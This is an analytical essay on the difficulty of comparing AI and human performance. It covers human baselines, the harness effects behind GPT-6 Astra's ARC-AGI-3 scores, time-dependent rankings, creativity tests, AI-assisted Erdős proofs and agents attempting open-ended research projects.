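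Mitchell's experiments change a problem's surface while keeping the idea behind it. For example, if *abc* becomes *abd*, *ijk* should become *ijl*. She and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. People still did well, but the models' scores fell sharply, which suggests that the models had relied on familiar sequences. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models scored poorly because they had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could run code to count.

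Her team has also asked models to state the rule behind an answer. On simplified ARC puzzles written as text, OpenAI's o3 matched people's accuracy, but its rules relied on accidental features of the examples more often than people's did. When the same puzzles were shown as pictures, models gave many more wrong answers, but they often described the right rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the models found the intended rules in text and understated it in pictures.

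### Zenil's test without people

Hector Zenil of King's College London wants to remove people from the comparison. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), he objects that even ARC requires a system to behave like a human. His team's test, SuperARC, instead measures how well a system finds the shortest description of some data and uses it to predict what comes next. He compares this with science, in which a few laws replace long tables of planetary positions.

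For example, given the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a system might write a program that prints those five numbers. The program is correct but captures no pattern, so it can't continue the sequence. A program that prints the square of each whole number also gives the sixth term, 36, and is much shorter than a list once the sequence is long. The test rewards the second kind of program and uses a mathematical theory of randomness to determine which sequences contain a pattern.

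The team tested leading language models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Some newer versions did worse than older ones. Zenil concludes that companies are training their models to do well on human-centred tests, which makes the models look intelligent without improving the deeper ability. The team also reported that its own method outperformed the language models, but that method started with an advantage because it was built on the same theory of compression as the test.

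Even without people, the test still needs a reference, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, as it does in Legg and Hutter's formula. For short sequences, the choice of language can decide which of two descriptions is shorter. It is also unclear what the scores predict. Nautilus opens its interview with Zenil by describing a 23-year-old amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Zenil replies that such systems are no longer pure language models, since developers have connected them to software that follows explicit logical rules. If so, his results may be of little use for judging the systems that people use for research.

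### From test scores to results at work

A test that measured no recognisable ability could still be useful if it predicted results. Employers learned how far to trust cognitive tests by comparing applicants' scores with their later performance on the job. Software development is a good field for checking whether AI scores predict performance too, because programmers use models heavily and leave public records.

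Test scores in software have risen quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, the best-known result for GPT-4o was 33 per cent in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 81 per cent in November 2025. But code that passes automatic checks may still need work. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' checks 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes, because of problems such as missing documentation and poor code quality.

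Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI affects programmers' output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent. Releases, the versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Both figures could be true because writing code is only part of the work behind a release, just as thinking is only part of a research project. If writing code takes up 36 per cent of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast makes the whole job only 1.3 times as fast. Or much of the extra code may have been less useful. Downloads are even harder to interpret because they depend on how much software people want as well as how well developers make it.

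A benchmark can rank models correctly and still exaggerate the effect of using them, so a gap of this kind doesn't show that the tests are worthless. A company could check the ranking by giving models with different scores the same month of work and seeing whether the higher-scoring ones get more done. For scientific research, such a trial might take years.

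## Choosing the person and making the conditions fair

To say that a machine did better than humans, someone has to choose a human result to compare it with, called the human baseline. The baseline can come from an average adult, a trained expert, the best person in the world, a team or, if researchers pool enough people, something like humanity as a whole. The same machine can score above one baseline and below another.

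*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives two human results for ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Panels of people solved every task, while the average individual solved 60 per cent. A machine that scored 80 per cent would do better than the average individual but worse than the panels.

A pooled baseline counts a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Ten people who each solve a different tenth of a test score 100 per cent together, though none scores above 10 per cent alone. On the original ARC, about ten people tried each task, with three attempts each, and *H-ARC* (2024) found that 98.8 per cent of the tasks were solved by at least one person. This is good evidence that people can solve the puzzles, but not that any one person could solve nearly all of them.

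Experts also differ widely in skill. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI solver's results with those of contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. On one task the solver beat the average contestant but not the gold medallists, and on the other two it was below average. The solver and the contestants worked under very different conditions, so they were not competing directly. Even an average contestant is one of a country's best young programmers, so a machine could score below all of them and still program better than nearly every adult.

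Different people are usually best at different tasks. A baseline made from the best human result on each task therefore describes a scientist who doesn't exist, and a machine could score below that composite while doing better overall than every real scientist. Altman's "smartest scientists" could mean either the composite or real individuals.

### How researchers report human baselines

In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support reliable claims about how people and machines differ, including claims of superhuman performance. They recommend that researchers decide which population to compare models with, test enough people from it, give people and models similar questions and instructions, and report how uncertain the human result is.

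*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks a company to state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how it recruited them and what resources they could use. The company should also report any differences between the human test and the AI's, or explain why if it tested no people. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, explains that without a human result on the same task, readers can't tell how a machine's score compares with a professional's.

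### Equal conditions and natural conditions

People and machines rarely work in the same way, so a tester has to decide which conditions to make equal.

| Condition | Reason to equalise it | Reason to let each side work as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Time | More time gives either side more chances to improve an answer | A few hours is a short time for a person but enough for a model to read and edit a paper hundreds of times |
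| Tools | A search engine or a program may supply the ability under test | Scientists use computers every day |
| Attempts | With a 20% chance per try, ten independent tries give an 89% chance of at least one success | Retrying is normal where checking an answer is cheap |
| Money | A large budget can make up for a poor method | A buyer cares about the cost of a good result |
| Prior exposure | A test of learning has to be new to both sides | Experience is much of what makes someone an expert |
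| Help from others | A hint may contain the idea that the test is looking for | Scientists work in groups, and companies run agents in groups |

The choice depends on what the result is for. Someone who wants to know whether a model can reason through a problem unaided should deny both sides a search engine. A laboratory director deciding whether to give a project to a person or a machine should let each work normally and compare the results and the costs. The Navier–Stokes proof Altman mentioned came from a run in which OpenAI chose the time, the tools and the number of agents, though his claim sounds like one about ability.

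Equal limits don't guarantee equal effort. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that had several days to produce a research paper. Both spent less than half of their budget for using the model, and one declared the project complete seven hours before the deadline. In another test, PostTrainBench, researchers prompted GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. The prompts made it use the time it had, but they also gave it a small amount of human help.

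### What "humans solve 100%" means in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games contain no words or cultural symbols, because the foundation wants to measure how efficiently a player learns something new.

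The ARC Prize Foundation recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one attempt at each game, which was cut off at 30 minutes. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 486 participants, while its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

About ten people tried each game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, and revised or dropped the others. The claim that "humans solve 100%" therefore follows from how the foundation chose the games, and no individual achieved that score.

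A fairly hard game can pass this rule. If one person in five can complete a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers complete it is about 62 per cent. A model that completes the game in one run out of five would meet the same standard just as often if it were given ten runs.

The foundation has published individual results for the 25 public games, which it made easier than the private ones. All ten players who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. The results add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

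A player also has to be efficient to get a full score. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the player took and h is roughly the median number among people who completed that level. The 1.15 limits the credit for beating the baseline. An AI that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Someone who completed every level but took one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score only 44 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

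In *momom2's shortform*, a pseudonymous critic calls the contrast between 100 per cent for humans and under 1 per cent for AI "basically p-hacking", or choosing an analysis to get the answer one wants. This seems too harsh, since the foundation published its rule and the detailed results for the public games. But the critic has a point, because the contrast compares a pooled human result with a single model's average score. The average tester's 48 per cent would have been a fairer comparison, though it comes from the easier public games, and the gap would still have been very large.

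### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

Six months later the gap had closed or narrowed a great deal, depending on the harness. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another on the same private games.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. From one move to the next, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets too long, which developers call compaction.

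| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the last row. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen a smaller effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it kept its reasoning and used compaction. Without them, the model had to work out the game again at every move.

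The 62.7 per cent is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all face the same interface. The 99.9 per cent measures how well Astra plays with the memory features OpenAI built for it. It is also the better figure for comparing Astra with a person, since the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, although the match isn't exact because they had no notepad.

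*ARC-AGI-3* gives a good reason to be wary of harnesses in general. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game but left it at 0 on a different one. A harness designed for particular games can add its designers' intelligence to the model's score. This worry applies less to keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history, which OpenAI also does in ChatGPT.

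Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, but only the latter score came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

On OpenAI's launch page, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describes Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That baseline includes only people who completed the level. Most attempts at the public games ended before the last level, so Astra was probably well ahead of the typical tester. It is less clear whether Astra would beat the best human player on each level, because the foundation compared it only with the median.

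People still cost less than Astra. ARC Prize paid testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize estimates that a brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of energy per game. The equivalent figure for Astra would be the cost of its electricity, not the price OpenAI charges.

### Rankings that change with the time allowed

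The time limit can determine whether people or AI agents score higher on a test. RE-Bench, published by METR in 2024, tested AI agents and 61 human experts on seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so this result doesn't describe one expert working for 32 hours.

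The models tested in RE-Bench are now two years old, but *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with newer ones. The study used AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions in which nobody knows the best possible answer and contestants can keep improving their programs for up to two weeks. In one contest the researchers reran, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 improved quickly and then levelled off. The ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them within days.

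Liu and colleagues rated answers in Elo points and worked out how many points a system would gain just by trying again. Suppose two equally good systems make n and m independent attempts. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the odds that the best one belongs to the first system are n to m. By Elo's formula, the first system's lead is

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Ten times as many attempts therefore add 400 points. At first, some of the agents gained points faster than this as their computing budgets grew, which suggests they were building on their earlier work. Later their gains fell below this rate, and they would have done better to use the budget for fresh attempts. The human contestants' gains instead grew with each doubling of time.

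Part of the human advantage may come from how the researchers chose the people. They picked the top contestants from the records of finished contests, which left out anyone who started well and then got stuck. The agents' ratings also stop at 72 hours, and this was the only contest in which both sides were timed the same way.

Dividing an agent's budget differently can also help. On a packing puzzle, three parallel sessions of another model, Kimi K2.7, scored 264 Elo points higher than one long session with the same total budget. By Elo's formula, the three sessions would produce the better answer about 82 per cent of the time.

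The ranking of two machines can also reverse as a task goes on. *Infrathon* (2026) tested agents on long tasks that involved improving the software AI runs on. After a quarter of the time, Astra led Claude by 84.0 to 79.2 on an average of rankings across the tasks. Halfway through, Claude led by 89.6 to 80.0, and it stayed ahead.

Fixing the time doesn't make a single run reliable, either. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models 36 long research and development tasks and found that performance varied substantially between runs. They describe the agents as closer to engineering optimisers than to fully autonomous researchers. A model with a one-week time horizon can still vary between runs, since the week refers to how long the tasks take people.

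### Rewriting a headline

Headlines are usually too short to state the conditions of a comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports on the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), in which teams of three students share a computer and have five hours to solve 12 problems.

OpenAI entered a group of models that solved all 12 problems, while the best human team solved 11. According to OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), the group's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest on its ninth submission. Eight rejected submissions would have added 160 penalty minutes to a student team's time, but penalties only break ties between teams that solve the same number of problems. The models could run code but had no internet access.

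OpenAI said that its system competed under the same conditions as the students. However, a commenter on jonathanirvings's blog quoted a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". Another commenter wondered what the run had cost. Google's model worked remotely and started ten minutes after the students. It solved 10 problems, which Google DeepMind (2025) says would have put it second among the 139 university teams.

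A headline that included the conditions might read: "Group of OpenAI models solves all 12 problems in student programming final, using its own test environment and unknown computing power; best of 139 student teams solves 11." The result is still impressive, but in the shorter headline, "humans" refers to student teams whose members shared a computer.

### Whether one person is the right opponent

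In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, the linguist Rodriguez Louro and the biologist Rodger (2026) object to comparing AI with an individual. They argue that human intelligence is mainly social, embodied and collective. A scientist depends on a language, methods and institutions that other people built, and groups can outperform even their most capable members when they have diverse views and communicate well. In their view, a test that isolates one person therefore removes much of what makes people intelligent. They say that AI systems "process information in isolation" and call the usual comparison a category error.

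One reply is that AI is collective too. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, so it starts with much of the shared knowledge that a scientist gets from teachers and libraries. Companies can also run thousands of copies together. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, which took place months after Rodriguez Louro and Rodger wrote, exchanged messages and built on one another's ideas, so it is hard to say they worked in isolation.

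A group of people gains from members who think differently, but copies of one model have had the same training and tend to share its blind spots. The strategy that beat KataGo at Go would have beaten every copy of it, so consulting a thousand copies would not have helped. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger add that about 80 per cent of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so a model learns from a small part of humanity. This matters less for Altman's claim than for claims about human intelligence in general, since scientists also publish most of their work in a few languages.

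Their objection is a good reason to choose the human side more carefully, but it doesn't make every comparison with one person a mistake. An employer choosing between a programmer and a model for a small job can reasonably compare the two. When 10,000 agents work on a famous problem, a research field is a fairer comparison than one professor. Both groups would also need similar budgets, and researchers today would normally use AI tools too. A fair contest with humanity as a whole would be even harder to arrange, because most of the machine's knowledge came from humanity.

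## Testing for new ideas

Ingenuity means finding a new idea when known methods fail, but knowledge or speed can sometimes produce the same result without it. Suppose someone opens a lock with a four-digit code. They may have already known the code. They may have tried all 10,000 codes at one per second, which takes at most two hours and 47 minutes. Or they may have noticed that each wheel feels slightly loose at the right digit, which let them find the code in at most 40 turns. Only the last method takes ingenuity, but you can't tell from the open lock which one they used.

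Language models know a great deal and work fast, so a test of their ingenuity has to control for both. Testers can limit the advantage of knowledge by using a question whose answer nobody has published, and the advantage of speed by fixing the budget and counting failed attempts.

### Kinds of creativity

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher Margaret Boden described creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or to the whole world. A pupil who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees has had an idea that is new to her, although Greek geometers had it more than 2,000 years earlier. Her teacher can give her credit because he knows nobody showed her the proof.

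In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice-president for science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems on a website, replied that the model had found published solutions that Bloom hadn't known about. The model had done a useful literature search, but the solutions weren't new.

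Boden also distinguished three ways of getting a new idea. Combination joins familiar ideas that people had kept apart, as when physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system. Exploration finds something new within accepted rules, such as a chess opening that nobody has played. Transformation changes the rules themselves. Nineteenth-century mathematicians, for example, dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and found consistent geometries in which a triangle's angles don't add up to 180 degrees.

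Some people doubt that a machine can have any new ideas. Ada Lovelace gave the classic version of this objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In 1950, Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because someone who knows a machine's rules doesn't automatically know all their consequences. He also asked how anyone could be certain that a person's original work was not just the growth of a seed planted by teaching. His first point is even stronger for today's models, whose rules no engineer wrote by hand. But surprise alone is a low standard. The results of a roulette wheel are surprising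 too, but they aren't ideas, so Margaret Boden was right to require value as well.

### Word-association tests

Psychologists have quick tests of creativity that both people and models can take. In the Alternative Uses Task, the test-taker lists creative uses for an everyday object, such as a rope. In the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker gives ten words that are "as different from each other as possible" (*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, 2026). A computer uses the contexts in which the words usually appear to estimate how far apart they are in meaning, then averages the distances. "Cat, dog, hamster" would score low and "hamster, treaty, velvet" much higher.

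In a study published in January 2026, Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared models with 100,000 people on this test. GPT-4 did better than the average person, but the more creative half of the participants averaged higher than any model, and the top tenth were further ahead. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) had ranked GPT-4 higher, finding that it outperformed 96 per cent of people when it always chose its most probable next word.

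These results are hard to reconcile. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half falls at about the 79th percentile, so a model at the 96th should have scored well above it. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions in the literature to differences in method, and separates more creative from less creative people instead of comparing a model with an average.

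More fundamentally, a high score doesn't require an idea. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) compares models with two baselines that have no creativity, one that picks random words from a dictionary and one designed to score high. The test rewards unrelated words, and random words are usually unrelated. The test may still indicate creativity in people, because they tend to drift towards related words when they have to think of them. A high score can show that a model avoids this habit, but not that it could find a useful connection between two distant subjects.

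### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts can judge whether an idea is both new and useful. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language technology researchers $300 each to write a research proposal within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics, and another model rewrote every proposal in the same style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the machine's writing. The 79 reviewers judged the machine's ideas more novel than the people's, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

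The machine generated 4,000 ideas per topic, but most were repeats. Removing duplicates left about 200, or 5 per cent, which a program then ranked. The people submitted one idea each, and most said they had thought of it on the spot. The study therefore compared a selection from thousands of machine ideas with what a researcher could offer at short notice.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers carried out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the machine's. Ideas were assigned at random within each researcher's preferred topics. Each researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing whether the idea came from a person or the machine. The table gives average scores out of 10.

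| | Human ideas, proposal | Human ideas, finished project | AI ideas, proposal | AI ideas, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the machine's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if every review counts separately, but four or five people reviewed each project, and their opinions of it aren't independent evidence. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

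An idea can look novel on paper because experienced researchers have already thought of it and seen why it wouldn't work, and the flaw shows up only when someone carries the idea out. The model in these studies dates from June 2024, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. Still, the scores fell when the proposals were carried out as projects, which is a good reason to distrust any claim about new ideas based only on proposals.

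Replacing the reviewers with models would make such studies cheaper, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with experts, models reviewing papers focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. The paper also examines whether a model's ideas, taken together, are spread across a field as human researchers' ideas are, which matters because a field can waste a lot of effort if everyone has the same good idea.

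### Erdős problem 1196

Open problems in mathematics can be judged without relying on a reviewer's impression, since a proof either works or doesn't. In April 2026 Liam Price, the 23-year-old amateur from the earlier discussion of Zenil's test, entered one of Erdős's problems into GPT-5.4 Pro and received a correct proof.

The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The set 4, 6, 9 is primitive, but 3, 6, 8 is not, because 3 divides 6. Erdős scored a set by adding 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, where log is the natural logarithm. In 1966 he and two colleagues conjectured that if a primitive set contains only numbers above some threshold, its score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved an upper limit of about 1.399 but could not lower it further.

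Mathematicians now explain the solution with random paths. Each path starts at a large number and repeatedly divides by a factor until it reaches 1, as in 12, 4, 2, 1. Every number on the path divides all the earlier ones, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of the path containing each member therefore add up to at most 1. If the steps are chosen with the right probabilities, the chance that the path contains n is close to 1/(n log n), which gives the conjectured limit.

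In effect, earlier work always divided by the largest prime factor, while the new proof picks a factor at random. The odds come from the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. It assigns log p to every power of a prime p and zero to all other numbers. From 12, for example, the proof divides by 3 with probability log 3/log 12, or 44 per cent, and by 2 or by 4 with probability 28 per cent each. This change removes the loss that had kept earlier limits too high.

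In *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Scientific American quotes Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, as saying that people who tried the problem had "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". The model used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics but never before applied to this kind of question. In Boden's terms, this was a combination that was new to the world. It also fits the definition of ingenuity, because experts had tried their usual methods and failed.

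Price contributed very little mathematics. He gave the model only the problem statement and didn't know the problem's history, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026). The model took about 80 minutes to find the solution and another 30 to write it up, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price thought the answer looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special.

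Experts contributed more after the proof existed. Lichtman called the model's own version "quite poor", and he and Tao shortened it to bring out the main idea. In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao distinguished between generating, verifying and digesting a proof. Digesting a proof means explaining how it fits with earlier and future work. He wrote that AI had made the first two steps very fast in this case, but that digesting the proof still needed experts' attention.

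A paper with the same title, by Boris Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), uses the method to settle several more conjectures and gives an unusually detailed account of who did what. GPT-5.4 Pro found the first proofs of problem 1196 and one other by itself. People supplied the idea of a downward path and suggested two of the supporting lemmas for a new proof of a result that Lichtman had already proved. The human authors wrote and checked all the final proofs. Alexeev works at OpenAI, and Barreto had said that he would soon join.

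We don't know how often Price failed. He told Scientific American that he was "just doing Erdős problems as I do sometimes". A single success shows that a model can find such an idea, but not how likely it is to find another.

### Counting the failures: FrontierMath Erdős

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that "successes are announced and failures are not". *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses this problem with a fixed list of problems. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. Each had to be one whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person produced it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had already solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques, so he picked the open problems that looked hardest and most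 interesting.

Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help or internet access, though it could search 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 in this run, but this cost $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it.

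They then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

A company that published only the cheapest success on each problem could truthfully report five important results for about $1,600. The full cost was more than $220,000, roughly 140 times as much. Astra also failed in 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems. Including six failures on problems it solved, Astra failed at least 178 times and succeeded 14 times.

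The successes are still remarkable. Problem 1, which Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem", dates from 1931. It concerns how small the largest member can be in a set of whole numbers where every selection of members has a different total. Doubling gives 1, 2, 4, 8, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member could never be smaller than the one doubling gives by more than some fixed factor, however many numbers the set contained. Astra proved that it can be smaller by any factor.

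Lean can confirm that a proof like this is correct but can't measure its originality. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Some of Astra's proofs seem to involve more than a small change. Its proof of problem 548, open since 1962, is "surprisingly short and elegant", and a short proof of a well-known conjecture suggests an overlooked idea more than raw computing power. Its four proofs of problem 126 appear to contain three different arguments. The proof of problem 571 is harder, and mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

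The score may understate Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. In an extreme case described in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), formalising an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines of Lean code. Results from later models may also change this assessment. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* page (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. But that count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI and at any cost, so it isn't a success rate.

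FrontierMath Erdős also can't be used to compare machines with mathematicians, because Bloom chose only problems that people had failed to solve, which set the human score at zero. The First Proof project instead uses problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but whose answers they had not published. In the second round, four AI systems together produced solutions that expert referees judged acceptable for 7 of the 10 problems. This is a pooled score, like the human ones for ARC, so any single system may not have solved all seven.

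Both tests give the machine a question to answer. The mathematician Daniel Litt says that in his own work, finding the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. Solving all 68 problems would not show that a machine could come up with the next list of problems.

### Whole research projects

Research also requires choosing an approach, noticing when it has failed and deciding what the evidence shows. Some developers have tested whether AI can do this by submitting machine-written papers to conferences under blind review. In 2025, one of three papers by AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a workshop. Such results have the same weakness as announced proofs, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI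 conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tried a stricter method in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study whose agents stopped with more than half of their budget unspent. They took the central questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for using the model and additional money for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results.

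The agents did all the engineering, though most of the collaborators Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. But the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents proposed approaches much like those the human authors had started with, and each paper scored highest or joint highest on originality, so a lack of initial ideas was not the main problem. But the agents gave up their ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found nothing and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "proof by example".

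The agents also made poor use of warnings from their own automated reviewers, which never accepted a draft and raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis's colleagues disagree about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early belief. The distinction matters for judging ingenuity, because a scientist can fail by dropping a good idea too soon as well as by never having one.

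Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them. The reviewers had also published their own answers to the same questions, which may have led them to judge the papers more harshly. The human authors had worked for months, and no person was given the same six days as the AI. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in similar ways. Newer models may do better, but METR's November finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful suggests the same weakness in open-ended research.

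### Rediscovering relativity

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test. A developer would train a model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The theory explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Einstein had to give up the idea that space and time were a fixed background to reach it. If the model succeeded, that would be a clear case of Boden's transformation.

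Running the test fairly would be difficult. Scanned books from before 1911 often carry later prefaces, notes and wrong dates, and a single page could give away the answer. The person writing the prompt also knows the answer and could hint at it. Asking the model to reconcile gravity with Einstein's 1905 theory, for example, would tell it which problem to work on, and choosing that problem was part of Einstein's achievement.

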